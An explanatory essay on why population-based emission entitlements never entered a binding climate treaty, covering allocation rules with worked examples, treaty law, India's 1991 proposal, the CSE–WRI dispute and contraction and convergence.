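# Why per-capita entitlements never entered a binding climate agreement

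## Ways to divide a global limit among countries

A tonne of carbon dioxide causes the same warming whichever country emits it, so limiting warming means limiting total global emissions. A per-capita entitlement is a country's share of a global limit in proportion to its population, so a country with 5 per cent of the world's people may emit 5 per cent of the permitted total. India argued for this way of dividing the limit in 1991, during the talks that produced the first climate treaty. Governments, campaigners and scholars have proposed versions of it ever since, but no climate treaty has adopted one.

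The failure of per-capita entitlements is puzzling because the rule is so simple. It requires little more than a global limit and a census, while some rival rules require emission records going back to the nineteenth century or forecasts of national income to 2100. Who pays under each rule and how a treaty comes to bind a state both bear on any explanation.

### Four rules and a worked example

Suppose the world consists of two countries. Country A has 100 million people and emits 600 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or 6 tonnes a person. Country B has 400 million people and emits 400 million tonnes, or 1 tonne a person. They agree to cut their joint emissions from 1,000 million tonnes a year to 800 million, and must decide how much each country may emit.

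Grandfathering sets each country's share of the limit in proportion to its current emissions. A accounts for 60 per cent of emissions today, so it gets 60 per cent of the limit, 480 million tonnes, and B gets 320 million. Both cut by a fifth. Van den Berg and colleagues (2019), in *Implications of various effort-sharing approaches for national carbon budgets and emission pathways*, classify this rule under sovereignty and give its justification as "acquired rights", meaning rights that rest on established custom and usage. The obvious objection is that a person in A keeps 4.8 tonnes and a person in B 0.8 only because A was emitting more when the counting began. Some calculations also include grandfathering without calling it that. Robiou du Pont and colleagues (2023) point out in *Effects of emissions allocations and ambition assessments immediately based on equity* that most studies of how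 to share out emissions start every country's path at its current level rather than at an equitable one, so a path that ends in equal shares can still be far from them for decades.

Equal per-capita shares divide the limit by population, regardless of present emissions. Dividing 800 million tonnes among 500 million people gives 1.6 tonnes each, so A gets 160 million tonnes and B gets 640 million. As van den Berg and colleagues summarize the argument for this method, all humans have an equal claim to a collective good such as the atmosphere, and no relevant difference between them entitles some to more of it.

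On paper, A must now cut its emissions by 73 per cent, while B may increase its own by 60 per cent. No country could cut that fast at home, so proposals of this kind usually include emissions trading, in which one holder sells unused allowances to another. Suppose actual emissions fall by a fifth in both countries, to 480 million tonnes in A and 320 million in B, as they would under grandfathering. A holds allowances for only 160 million tonnes, so it must buy another 320 million from B, which has that many to spare. At an assumed price of $50 a tonne, A pays B $16 billion a year, which is $160 for each person in A and $40 to each person in B. Total emissions are 800 million tonnes under either rule, and the only difference is who pays whom. A's negotiators will consider the $16 billion before they consider the philosophy behind the rule.

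Equal cumulative shares also count a country's past emissions against its present share, a principle called historical responsibility. A strong fact in its favour is that developed countries produced 79 per cent of emissions between 1850 and 2000, a figure that Bevins and a co-author cite in *What Is Equity in the Context of Climate Negotiations?*, a World Resources Institute commentary. The calculation needs a carbon budget, the total carbon dioxide that the world can still emit for a given chance of staying below a given warming. Suppose the budget is 20 billion tonnes, enough for 25 years at 800 million tonnes a year, and that A has already emitted 24 billion tonnes and B 6 billion. Past emissions and the remaining budget total 50 billion tonnes, or 100 tonnes for each of the 500 million people (holding population constant). A's people are entitled to 10 billion tonnes but have already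 used 24 billion, so A's remaining share is minus 14 billion tonnes, and B's is plus 34 billion.

Applying this rule to real data, van den Berg and colleagues also found negative budgets for the United States and Russia, and budgets of roughly zero for Japan and the European Union. The results depend on choices that population data cannot settle. One is the year from which to count emissions (1850, 1970 or 1990). Starting in 1850 instead of 1990 added about 60 billion tonnes each to the budgets of China and India. Another is how much to discount old emissions. They used rates of 1.6 to 2.8 per cent a year, partly because natural processes have since removed some of that carbon dioxide from the air and partly because early industrialisers had only inefficient technology.

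Under the ability-to-pay approach, richer countries make deeper cuts, with wealth usually measured by gross domestic product (GDP) per person. In van den Berg and colleagues' version, a country's percentage cut is proportional to the cube root of its GDP per person. They use the cube root to keep the effect mild, because each further cut costs more than the last. A country with twice the world's average income cuts by 26 per cent more than the average, so 12.6 per cent when the average is 10 per cent. If people in A are eight times as rich as people in B, A cuts at twice B's rate. Measured from today's emissions, A cuts by 25 per cent and B by 12.5 per cent, leaving them 450 and 350 million tonnes.

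That is surprisingly close to grandfathering, because the rule divides up the cut and keeps each country's existing emissions as the starting point. Even if A had to cut at eight times B's rate, it would keep about 415 million tonnes, far more than the 160 million it gets from equal shares. *The effects of fair allocation principles on energy system model designs* (2024) records a separate criticism, that the rule considers only what countries can afford now and leaves out how they became able to afford it.

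| Rule | A's share (million tonnes a year) | B's share (million tonnes a year) | A's yearly payment to B, if A emits 480 and B emits 320 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfathering | 480 | 320 | none |
| Ability to pay (A eight times as rich per person) | 450 | 350 | $1.5 billion |
| Equal per-capita shares | 160 | 640 | $16 billion |
| Equal cumulative shares (spread over 25 years) | −560 | 1,360 | $52 billion |

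Real countries do not sort as neatly as A and B, and the two most populous, India and China, no longer gain from the same rule. In van den Berg and colleagues' results, India got its smallest budget under grandfathering, as one would expect of a populous country with low emissions. China got a larger budget under grandfathering than under equal per-capita shares, because by 2010 its share of world emissions had overtaken its share of world population. Its smallest budget came from the ability-to-pay rule.

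The results were more uniform for rich countries. Every rule except grandfathering gave the United States, the European Union and Japan less than they would emit if the world made its cuts wherever they were cheapest. If it did, all three would have to buy allowances under those rules, as A does. With a global budget of about 1,000 billion tonnes, the American budget ranged from 160 billion under the most generous rule to below minus 300 billion under a rule that combines past emissions with income.

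No technical test can determine the right rule. A report on equity from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) cites a critical review that found many studies claim to be value-neutral without justification. Negotiators have not settled the matter either. The 1992 climate convention rests on "common but differentiated responsibilities", the principle that all states must act but not equally. Bevins and a co-author describe two interpretations of this principle, neither of which is about population as such. Some governments read it as a point about who caused the problem, and others as a point about who can afford to fix it.

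Some proposals count tonnes of carbon and others count tonnes of carbon dioxide, which regularly causes confusion. A carbon atom has a mass of 12 units and a carbon dioxide molecule 44, so one tonne of carbon corresponds to 3.67 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The equal share of 1.6 tonnes of carbon dioxide per person therefore equals 0.44 tonnes of carbon, and a price of $50 per tonne of carbon dioxide is about $183 per tonne of carbon. Limits can also differ in whether they cover carbon dioxide alone or all greenhouse gases, and in whether they include emissions from clearing forests, which makes a large difference to Brazil.

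### What "binding" means

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law, and its parties must observe it in good faith, as Wewerinke-Singh and Doebbler (2016) explain in *The Paris Agreement*. But a treaty can be legally binding without making the size of each national target binding. *The Legal Character of the Paris Agreement* (2015), a primer on the international law blog Opinio Juris, gives the example of the 1992 convention, which expressed its emissions target only as an "aim".

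Of the two main agreements under the convention, only the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set legally binding emission targets, which applied to developed countries. The Paris Agreement of 2015 is also a treaty, but countries choose their own targets, and Bodansky (2021) states explicitly in *Paris Agreement*, a guide for the United Nations, that they have no obligation to achieve them.

Lawyers describe this difference as one between obligations of result and obligations of conduct, terms the International Court of Justice used in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. A state breaches an obligation of result if it fails to achieve the result, but breaches an obligation of conduct only if it fails to use the means at its disposal. If A has accepted 160 million tonnes as an obligation of result, it breaks the treaty by emitting 200 million and buying no allowances. If A has only promised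 its best efforts to meet that limit, it could emit 300 million and still comply, provided it really tried. The court held that, under the Paris Agreement, submitting a national target is an obligation of result, while pursuing measures to meet it is an obligation of conduct.

The court limited each government's discretion over those targets by holding that every target must reflect the country's highest possible ambition and that all of them together must be capable of limiting warming to 1.5°C. How much this changes is open to doubt. Rajamani, in *The International Court of Justice on the Mitigation Obligations*, finds part of the court's reasoning a stretch and observes that the agreement's own compliance procedure holds countries to account for failing to submit a target, but not for what the target contains. The court's advisory opinions are also not binding, as the Earth Negotiations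 Bulletin notes in its *Summary report, 23 July 2025* (2025). The factors the court named for judging one country's effort against another's (past emissions, level of development, national circumstances) do not include population.

An agreement can be legally binding without being enforceable. *Towards a Workable and Effective Climate Regime*, a volume from before the Paris conference, separates five questions that people tend to conflate when they call an agreement legally binding: whether it is a treaty, which of its provisions create obligations, whether those are precise enough to constrain anyone, whether a court could apply them, and whether anything enforces them. A binding per-capita entitlement would at least have to be in a treaty, create an obligation, and be precise enough to constrain countries, and its figure would have to come from a population count. Kyoto's targets would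 meet the first three requirements, but they were percentages of each country's past emissions, in most cases those of 1990.

### Consensus and ratification

Governments negotiate climate agreements at the Conference of the Parties, the yearly meeting of the states that have joined the 1992 convention. *The challenge of consensus decision-making in UN climate negotiations* (Depledge, 2024) traces the conference's practice of deciding by consensus to an unresolved dispute over voting. The draft rules of procedure offered a two-thirds vote as a last resort, but oil-exporting states rejected it for substantive decisions, and the United States and some European countries rejected any vote on money. The voting rule has stayed in draft since 1995, so consensus applies by default.

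UN climate meetings have no agreed definition of consensus. Delegates generally take it to mean that no country states an objection, but how it is applied depends a good deal on who is chairing. In 2009, opposition from six countries prevented the formal adoption of the Copenhagen Accord. A year later in Cancún, the conference president overruled Bolivia's objection on the grounds that consensus does not mean unanimity.

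In the two-country world, B has 80 per cent of the people but cannot outvote A. A president might also try to declare a text adopted over A's objection, but A, whose $16 billion the text depends on, would not take part. The one way around consensus is to amend the treaties themselves, which the members may do by a three-quarters vote. Each government must still ratify such an amendment individually, so a majority cannot use it to impose a share on anyone.

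A state formally consents to a treaty by ratifying it, which may happen long after signature or never. Within a year, 84 states had signed the Kyoto Protocol, but many were reluctant to ratify it before seeing its detailed rules, according to the UNFCCC's *A Guide to the Climate Change Convention and Its Kyoto Protocol* (2002). The United States ratified the 1992 convention but never ratified Kyoto, so it had no Kyoto target to meet. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (United Nations, 1980), a treaty creates no obligations for an outside state without that state's consent.

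Treaties also set a threshold for coming into force. The Paris Agreement required ratification by at least 55 parties that together produce at least 55 per cent of global emissions. Population plays no part in the second condition. Under the same rule, B in the example, with 40 per cent of emissions, could not bring a treaty into force without A, however many people B has.

States can also leave climate treaties. The American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement took effect on 27 January 2026, and a separate exit from the 1992 convention is due in 2027, as EconoTimes reported in *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026). The International Court of Justice held that customary international law obliges every state to prevent significant harm to the climate system, even if it belongs to no climate treaty. But this is a duty of due diligence and does not set a limit in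 tonnes.

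## India's 1991 case for equal shares and the climate convention

India's proposal grew out of a dispute over how to calculate each country's contribution to global warming. In 1990 the World Resources Institute (WRI), a research group in Washington, published figures that attributed nearly half of global warming to developing countries. Until then, the common view had been that industrialised countries caused most of it. WRI ranked China fourth and India fifth among the world's emitters. In January 1991 Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain of the Centre for Science and Environment (CSE), an environmental pressure group in Delhi, published a reply, *Global Warming in an Unequal World*. They put India's contribution at almost nothing and called the WRI report an example of "environmental colonialism" (Agarwal and Narain, 1991).

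WRI was mainly concerned about the future. Its president, Gus Speth, accepted that industrialised countries were largely responsible for the problem so far and had the most resources to act. But he calculated that global emissions would rise by 28 per cent if China and India alone reached the world average per person, and by 68 per cent if they matched France. Agarwal and Narain quoted these figures as examples of blaming the victim, since the two countries had over a third of the world's people but emitted far less than a third of its greenhouse gases.

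### Dividing up the natural sinks

Oceans, forests and soils, known as natural sinks, absorb much of the carbon dioxide that people emit. By WRI's figures, human activity released about 8,500 million tonnes of carbon a year as carbon dioxide. Sinks absorbed 4,800 million tonnes of this, and 3,700 million stayed in the air. Only the part that stays adds to warming, so a country's responsibility depends heavily on how much of the absorption it gets credit for.

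WRI credited each country with a share of the world's natural absorption of greenhouse gases in proportion to its emissions. A country that produced 12 per cent of the world's methane, for instance, was responsible for 12 per cent of the methane that accumulated. The United States was credited with the absorption of 2,519 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and India, which had 3.4 times as many people, with 604 million. That is about 10 tonnes for each American and 0.7 for each Indian. WRI had in effect grandfathered the sinks, though it presented the result as a measurement.

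Agarwal and Narain treated the sinks as common property and divided them among countries by population. The United States had 4.73 per cent of the world's people, so its "permissible" emissions were the same share of 4,800 million tonnes, or 227 million. India, with 16.18 per cent, got 777 million. The Centre for Science and Environment later called these allowances "per capita emission entitlements". The table gives the main steps for four countries, in millions of tonnes of carbon. The last two rows also include methane and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs, refrigerant gases that damage the ozone layer), converted to the amount of carbon with the same warming effect.

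| | United States | Brazil | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of world population | 4.73% | 2.85% | 21.53% | 16.18% |
| Permissible carbon dioxide | 227 | 137 | 1,034 | 777 |
| Actual carbon dioxide | 1,228 | 1,254 | 596 | 295 |
| Excess or unused allowance | 1,001 over | 1,117 over | 437 unused | 482 unused |
| Net emissions of all gases, CSE | 1,532 | 1,017 | 35 | 0.7 |
| Net emissions of all gases, WRI | 1,000 | 610 | 380 | 230 |

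Between the fourth row and the fifth comes a step that is easy to miss. Low emitters left 1,460 million tonnes of their carbon dioxide allowances unused, and Agarwal and Narain handed these to the countries over their limits, in proportion to population. The United States received 192 million tonnes, which reduced its excess to 809 million. They repeated the procedure for methane, which left the United States with 373 million tonnes. No natural sink absorbs CFCs, so all 350 million tonnes of American CFCs counted, and the three figures add up to 1,532 million. China and India stayed within their carbon dioxide and methane allowances, so CFCs were all they had left. (China's total is 35 million tonnes in the text of the report and 32 million in its appendix.)

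Under the new method, industrialised countries' share of net emissions rose from 53 per cent to 67 per cent, but results were mixed within both North and South. Japan, West Germany, Britain and France all came out better than they had under WRI's method. France was only 43 million tonnes over its carbon dioxide limit, and the unused allowances covered all of the excess. Brazil came out much worse, and Laos, a very poor country that was losing its forests, had net emissions of 19 tonnes per person, three times the American figure.

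Brazil's result depended on the estimate used for forest loss in the Brazilian Amazon, and estimates ranged from 1.4 to 8 million hectares a year. WRI used the highest, from 1987, as the average for the decade, although it acknowledged elsewhere that 1987 might have been exceptional. It was the last year in which landholders could claim tax credits for clearing forest. With a ten-year average instead, the carbon from deforestation fell from 1,200 to 380 million tonnes, Brazil's share of world net emissions fell from 18 per cent to 4 per cent, and the industrialised countries' share rose to 79 per cent.

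Agarwal and Narain also claimed that one American was equal to 8,150 Indians in net emissions. The ratio is so large because subtracting the allowance leaves India with almost no net emissions to divide by. Before the subtraction, their figures put an American's carbon dioxide emissions at about 14 times an Indian's, which is still a large gap and a sounder basis for the argument.

### A price for unused shares

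After the accounting, the report proposed a trading scheme. Every country would receive a quota in proportion to its population and could sell what it did not use at a fixed price. The quotas would add up to what the sinks could absorb. Countries still over their limits after buying would pay a fine on the excess, at a higher rate, into a global climate protection fund. The fund would help countries harmed by climate change and develop cleaner technology for general use.

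Agarwal and Narain took their price from a study for the Dutch government by the International Project for Sustainable Energy Paths, which had also divided a limit on future emissions by population. They printed it as $15 per 1,000 tonnes of carbon, which must be a slip because their totals are right only at $15 per tonne. At that price, India's unused quota of 482 million tonnes of carbon dioxide would bring in $7.2 billion a year and its unused methane quota another $1.1 billion, making the report's total of $8.3 billion.

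The $8.3 billion was about half of what India was investing each year in its power sector. China would have received $11.3 billion. The United States would have paid $6.3 billion for other countries' quotas and, at $25 a tonne, $38.3 billion in fines, a total of about $179 per American each year. The fund would have collected about $90 billion a year.

All of the $90 billion would have come from industrialised and oil-rich countries. Yet a fine of $25 a tonne on Brazil's 1,017 million tonnes would have been about $25 billion, more than the Soviet Union's. Agarwal and Narain left Brazil off the list of payers without explaining why, though they clearly thought its emissions figure was wrong. The scheme also set no firm limit on emissions, because a country willing to pay the fine could emit as much as it liked. The United States, which would have paid the most, was unlikely to volunteer. By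 Agarwal and Narain's own account, it had agreed to a far smaller fund for protecting the ozone layer in 1990 only after considerable pressure from European governments.

### Survival emissions, and the critics

The report's most influential idea was probably its distinction between "luxury emissions" and "survival emissions", although its calculations did not use it. Agarwal and Narain asked whether it was fair to equate the carbon dioxide from large cars in Europe and North America with the methane from draught cattle and rice fields on which subsistence farmers in West Bengal or Thailand depended. They criticised WRI for failing to separate the two.

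Their own calculation did not separate survival emissions from others either. It divided the methane sink by population and treated a tonne from a rice field like a tonne from a leaking gas pipeline. As a result, Bangladesh, where nearly all the methane came from rice and livestock, was over its methane limit, while Japan was under its own. Bangladesh would have had to pay $434 million a year for the excess, though it would still have gained overall from selling carbon dioxide quotas. A treaty based on equal shares would therefore need a separate rule to protect survival emissions.

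The report drew enough attention for the journal *Global Environmental Change* to invite comments on the dispute. *Debate renewed on blame for global warming*, published in *Down To Earth* in October 1992, reprinted extracts from these comments. *Down To Earth* was CSE's own magazine, so the selection may have favoured the report, but it included a severe critic, Harold Brookfield of the Australian National University.

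Jodha (1992), of a mountain-development institute in Kathmandu, agreed that WRI had relied on outdated and single-year figures for deforestation. Brookfield was surprised that Agarwal and Narain had used WRI's figures for emissions from deforestation at all, given how uncertain such estimates were. They had used them deliberately, to show that dividing the sinks differently was enough to make India and China come out nearly blameless, even on data they considered biased against developing countries. This argument works for India but not for Brazil. India was using well under half of its carbon dioxide allowance, so no plausible correction would put it over the limit.

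A French contributor, Daniel Théry, raised a different problem with the data. The amount of methane in the air varied from year to year for natural reasons and fell in 1968 and from 1974 to 1978, so WRI's index could not be calculated for those years. CSE's allowances had the same weakness to a lesser degree, because they were based on the same estimates of yearly absorption and would have fluctuated with them.

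Brookfield objected mainly to using population as the basis, which he called "quite unrelated" to natural sinks. This is physically true, since the ocean does not absorb more carbon because more people live in India. But none of the ocean's capacity is reserved for American carbon either, so WRI's division was no more natural than CSE's. Théry argued that an index for allocating responsibility had to account for each country's population.

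Brookfield also pointed out that most of the world's population growth was in developing countries, so their quotas would grow while everyone else's shrank. This objection was stronger, and Agarwal and Narain did not answer it in their report. They could have proposed fixing the shares by the population of a particular year, but did not.

His third complaint was that the scheme was a licence to pollute. He compared it to letting burglars go free until the police had dealt with corporate fraud. He accepted that the North had to bear the burden of cutting emissions for now, but predicted that if China only doubled its low use of fossil fuels per person, its emissions would pass those of the United States early in the next century. One reply is that a country selling its unused quota loses $15 for every extra tonne it emits, so it has a reason to limit its emissions. The other is that the quota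 is also a limit, and by 2010 China's share of world emissions had exceeded its share of world population.

Zhao Songqiao of the Chinese Academy of Sciences accepted the distinction between survival and luxury emissions but found "environmental colonialism" too strong a term. He thought WRI had probably just put too much emphasis on deforestation.

### India's draft treaty

In December 1990 the UN General Assembly set up a committee to negotiate a climate convention in time for the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992. Rajan (1994), in *India and the North-South Politics of Global Environmental Issues*, reconstructed India's part in the talks from confidential papers and interviews with officials. He found that environment ministry officials had already thought of equal shares but made them a specific proposal only after CSE's report impressed the government. Agarwal and Narain had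 meanwhile attacked the same ministry for keeping quiet about WRI's figures.

India presented a complete draft convention at the committee's second session, in Geneva in June 1991. The draft was a "non-paper", an informal document that does not carry a government's official seal. Chandrasekhar Dasgupta, the foreign ministry official who led the Indian delegation, introduced it. He told the committee that "excessive levels of per capita emissions", not emissions as such, had caused global warming, because the problem would not have arisen if every country had emitted as little per person as developing countries did.

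Dasgupta derived a rule from this, which Raghavan reported in the magazine *Third World Resurgence* that September. Developed countries would sharply cut their emissions per person while those of developing countries rose, until the two converged over the long term. All states would undertake not to exceed a common ceiling per person, and developing countries would take on obligations as soon as they reached it. In the two-country example, A would come down from 6 tonnes a person, while B could go up from 1 tonne and would have no legal duty until it reached the ceiling. In the meantime, developing countries might consider "feasible measures", provided developed countries paid the full extra cost.

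The speech was milder than CSE's scheme. India kept the principle of equality per person but postponed its effect, giving no figure for the ceiling and no date for reaching it. The speech included no tradable quotas or fines. Developed countries would pay for specific measures rather than compensate other people for using up their share of the atmosphere.

Even so, most developed countries considered it an extreme position, according to Rajan. They objected to a common level of emissions per person and to exempting developing countries from obligations. The exception was France, whose delegate expressed "objective sympathy" for ceilings per person. France's own paper included a similar idea but also sought to account for national income and total emissions.

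The reaction among developing countries hurt the proposal more, because India had intended the draft partly to unite them. China supported convergence. Vanuatu, speaking for 34 small island countries, gave the Indian paper broad support, but the islands also wanted commitments from all states, since rising seas threatened them regardless of who was responsible. Brazil, Malaysia and Mexico were non-committal on convergence. Saudi Arabia, with a small population and high emissions, strongly opposed it.

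Agarwal and Narain's tables can be used to compare these positions with what each country stood to gain or lose. The middle column gives a country's carbon dioxide emissions as a multiple of its equal share of the sinks.

| Country | Emissions relative to equal share | Position on convergence in 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| India | 0.4 | proposed it |
| China | 0.6 | supported it |
| Mexico | 1.4 | non-committal |
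| France | 1.8 | sympathetic, with other criteria added |
| Malaysia | 3.1 | non-committal |
| Saudi Arabia | 3.6 | opposed |
| United States | 5.4 | opposed any emission targets |
| Brazil | 9.2 | non-committal |

The only two countries in the table that emitted less than their equal share were also the only two that backed the idea without conditions. Eight countries are too few to prove a link, and Brazil's figure includes the disputed deforestation estimate. A rule based on population divided the developing countries because some of them, unlike India, already emitted more per head than the world could absorb.

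### Six months to abandonment

India was in a poor position to fight for the proposal alone. In the month of the Geneva session, its foreign exchange reserves had dropped to about $1 billion, enough for two weeks of imports, and it was seeking loans from the International Monetary Fund. Indian officials had also studied an American government report suggesting that the United States could influence developing countries' emissions through aid and the development banks. In August 1991 a committee of senior civil servants told the delegation to avoid becoming isolated. It also endorsed the foreign ministry's suggestion that India could, as a fallback, accept a weak and general convention so long as it placed no unfair legal obligations on the country.

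At the Geneva session, the European Community and Japan had proposed "pledge and review", under which each country would set its own policies, report on them and submit to a formal review. India objected that this could let rich countries interfere in its energy and industrial policy. At the third session, in Nairobi in September, Dasgupta's delegation still referred to convergence but added an offer that developing countries might sign contracts for particular projects if developed countries paid the full extra cost. At the next session, 43 developing countries put forward a joint proposal along these lines.

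The Indian cabinet discussed the negotiations for the first time on 3 December 1991 and approved a position that still included equal shares. The fourth session opened in Geneva six days later. By its end the G-77 and China, the bloc in which developing countries negotiate at the United Nations, had united behind nearly everything India wanted, including new money, technology on favourable terms and the principle that developed countries bore the main responsibility. Equal shares were the one major part of Indian policy that the bloc as a whole would not accept, and India dropped them after the session.

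Weinger (2023), in *Thirty years on*, used the committee's audio archive to trace proposals that did not make it into the convention, including per-capita convergence. He attributes such losses mainly to the consensus procedure, which let the United States hold up the talks, and to rich countries' much larger delegations (at the first session the United States had 27 representatives and India had 3). This explanation fits the fate of binding emission targets very well but fits the fate of equal shares less well, because India had withdrawn them from its demands months before the final bargaining, for lack of support on its own side. Developed countries would almost certainly have blocked the proposal if it had got that far.

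The last session, in New York in the spring of 1992, focused on what the United States would sign. President Bush's attendance in Rio was in doubt, and other developed countries did not want a convention without the world's largest emitter. Dasgupta had already concluded that the Americans were ready for a convention with "minimal obligations" for everyone. He advised his government that India could accept this if nobody reopened the question of reviewing developing countries' plans. The committee's chairman, Jean Ripert of France, produced a clean text and discussed it with about 25 delegations. He told them privately that they could not renegotiate the clauses on developed countries' emissions, because the United States would accept no change.

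India's prime minister approved instructions that allowed India to stay out of the convention if the text did not meet its main concerns, but only if at least China stayed out too. China showed no sign of doing so, and Indian negotiators turned to smaller gains. They confined the country-by-country review to developed countries' reports and got "full" added to the promise to pay developing countries' "agreed full incremental costs". The committee adopted the convention on 9 May 1992. India's delegate told the closing meeting that the convention was "all that is possible at the present moment". Malaysia's delegate refused to join in the adoption.

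### What the convention kept

The convention mentions per capita emissions in one sentence of its preamble. It states that the largest share of past and current emissions came from developed countries, that "per capita emissions in developing countries are still relatively low", and that developing countries' share will grow to meet their social and development needs. This is a statement of fact, and the preamble creates no obligations, so the sentence neither sets a ceiling on emissions nor requires any country to act because its emissions per person are high.

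Article 3.1 contains the convention's principle for sharing the effort. Efforts to protect the climate should reflect "equity", each country's capabilities and the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", so developed countries should take the lead. Governments that favour equal shares have read them into the word "equity" ever since, but the article does not define the word. India demanded equal entitlements again in the talks after Kyoto.

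Little of this language came from India's draft. In November 1990, two months before CSE published its report, ministers at the Second World Climate Conference declared that equity and "common but differentiated responsibility" should be the basis of any response and that developed countries must take the lead. They also agreed that developing countries' emissions would have to grow from their "relatively low energy consumption". Rajan traces the phrase about differentiated responsibility to a compromise earlier that year, when developing countries wanted a reference to the "main responsibility" of developed countries and the United States and Britain resisted it. The 1992 preamble chiefly changed the measure from energy consumption to emissions per person.

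The convention set a non-binding aim for the industrialised countries listed in its Annex I to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. Each country's aim was therefore based on its own past emissions, as under grandfathering.

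## Contraction and convergence

In its 1991 speech, India asked for emissions per person to converge over the long term but named no ceiling or date. The Global Commons Institute (GCI), a small campaigning group in London, turned the same idea into a formula. Aubrey Meyer, a professional musician, co-founded the Institute in 1990 and spent the next two decades pressing governments to adopt its scheme, which he called "contraction and convergence". Total world emissions would fall under a cap (contraction), while national shares would move from what countries emit now to equality per person by an agreed date (convergence).

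Meyer presented contraction and convergence as a compromise between two rules. *The Kyoto Protocol and the Emergence of "Contraction and Convergence"*, his 1998 account of the campaign for the Global Commons Institute, described the United States as favouring equal percentage cuts from current levels and India as favouring shares by population. The scheme starts from the American rule and ends at the Indian one. In 1990 the United States produced about 25 per cent of the world's carbon dioxide emissions and India, with over three times as many people, about 3 per cent, so each country's preferred rule was very unfavourable to the other.

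He argued more from necessity than from justice. Every government could find a criterion that suited it (Australia, rich in coal, preferred to count emissions per unit of exports), and some 200 governments with 200 criteria would never agree on a falling total. They therefore needed a single rule that everyone could recognise as fair. His account of the deadlock is persuasive, but the need for a single fair rule does not single out allocation by population, because an equal percentage cut is just as simple and the United States thought it fair.

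### The formula

In 1996, the Global Commons Institute offered governments a draft treaty, *Contraction and Convergence*. Under the draft, governments would agree on a maximum concentration of carbon dioxide in the air and use it to set a world emissions budget for each year. A formula would then divide that budget among countries. The draft suggested 2045 as the convergence year, partly because it would be the centenary of the United Nations.

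The simplest formula moves each share along a straight line:

*share = starting share + (years elapsed ÷ length of transition) × (population share − starting share)*

In the two-country example, A starts with 60 per cent of emissions and has 20 per cent of the people. Suppose the cap falls evenly from 1,000 to 800 million tonnes during the transition. Halfway through, the cap is 900 million tonnes and A's share is 40 per cent.

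| | Cap (million tonnes) | A's share | A's quota | B's quota | Tonnes per person in A | Tonnes per person in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 60% | 600 | 400 | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| Halfway | 900 | 40% | 360 | 540 | 3.6 | 1.35 |
| Convergence | 800 | 20% | 160 | 640 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

B's quota grows throughout, although the world total is falling. After convergence the shares stay fixed, so any further cut in the cap reduces both quotas by the same percentage.

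GCI's own formula works one year at a time. Each year a country's share moves a fraction, *f*, of the remaining distance to its share of world population:

*next year's share = this year's share + f × (population share − this year's share)*

*Convergence formula*, a guide to an interactive climate model, gives two forms of *f*. The linear form is 1 divided by the number of years left. With 20 years left, A's share has 40 percentage points to fall and loses a twentieth of that, or 2 points. The next year it loses a nineteenth of the remaining 38 points, which is again 2, so the share follows the same straight line.

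The exponential form, *f* = e^(−*a*(1 − *t*)), keeps *f* close to zero at first and raises it to 1 in the convergence year. Here *t* is the fraction of the transition that has passed, and *a* is a number for negotiators to choose, though few ministers would think to argue about it. *Distribution of a Global CO2 Budget* (Wittmann and Wolfsteiner, 2023) quotes Meyer's advice that an *a* of 4 "gives an even balance". Over a 20-year transition it does, leaving A with just over 40 per cent at the halfway point. With an *a* of 6, the default in the interactive model, A still has about 53 per cent at that point, or 479 million tonnes instead of 360 million. At $50 a tonne, the difference is worth about $6 billion in that year alone.

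### What the dates are worth

The convergence date matters even more. If the cap stays at 800 million tonnes after reaching that level, immediate equal shares would give A a total of 6.8 billion tonnes over 40 years. Straight-line convergence would give it 10.5 billion if completed in 20 years and 13.9 billion if completed in 40, while full grandfathering would give it 20.4 billion. Moving the convergence date from year 20 to year 40 is therefore worth about $167 billion to A, all of it at B's expense.

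Meyer and Hildyard (1997), in *Climate and Equity after Kyoto*, assumed a limit of 450 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the air and convergence by 2030, when everyone would be entitled to about 1 tonne of carbon a year (3.67 tonnes of carbon dioxide). Under these assumptions, Britain would have to cut its emissions by 50 per cent and the United States by 77 per cent. China could increase its emissions by 41 per cent and Bangladesh by more than twentyfold. After 2030 all quotas would fall together, to 0.2 tonnes of carbon per person by 2100.

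China used up its 41 per cent within about a decade. Late convergence benefits any country whose share of world emissions is larger than its share of world population, so by 2010 China stood to gain from a delay that would have hurt it in 1997.

Negotiators would also have to decide which year's population to use. Suppose B's population grows from 400 million to 600 million during the transition while A's stays at 100 million. If the formula uses current population, A ends up with a seventh of the cap, or 114 million tonnes, and everyone has 1.14 tonnes. If it uses the starting year's population, A keeps its 160 million tonnes, which gives people in A 1.6 tonnes each and people in B only 1.07. Using the starting year therefore shifts 46 million tonnes a year from B to A, worth $2.3 billion, and means emissions per person never quite converge.

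GCI's 1996 draft used United Nations population projections and allowed governments to freeze the figures after a fixed year, such as the convergence date. Countries with growing populations would lose few emission entitlements before that date if the figures were frozen then, but many if they were frozen at the start of the transition.

### Endorsements and negotiating positions

GCI and its allies kept long lists of supporters. The most important name on them is the Africa Group, the negotiating group of African states, because it was a group of governments speaking in a negotiation. *Global Equity & Climate Change*, a 1998 history from GLOBE International, a network of parliamentarians who backed GCI, reprints the Africa Group's statement to a session of the climate talks in August 1997. The group said that governments could agree on a global ceiling only by adopting "the principle of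 per capita emissions rights", and that those rights must "fully take into account the reality of population growth". It also wanted "a mutually agreed point of convergence".

The statement contained no formula, cap or date, and did not use the phrase "contraction and convergence". On population growth, the African governments asked for the opposite of an early freeze. They admitted that per-capita rights were "not an easy goal" and said they would need money and technology. According to GLOBE International, they repeated their call on the final night at Kyoto that December, and the United States answered that it was not the moment.

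The European Parliament came closer to GCI's scheme in its *Resolution on climate change in the run-up to the Buenos-Aires Conference* of 17 September 1998. It wanted a binding world limit on emissions, with first shares that followed the Kyoto targets. Shares would then move gradually to "an equitable distribution of emissions rights on a per capita basis" by a date in the twenty-first century that governments would agree on. This amounts to contraction and convergence, though the resolution did not use that name. But the Parliament did not negotiate climate treaties, and could only call on the European Commission and the member states to take the lead.

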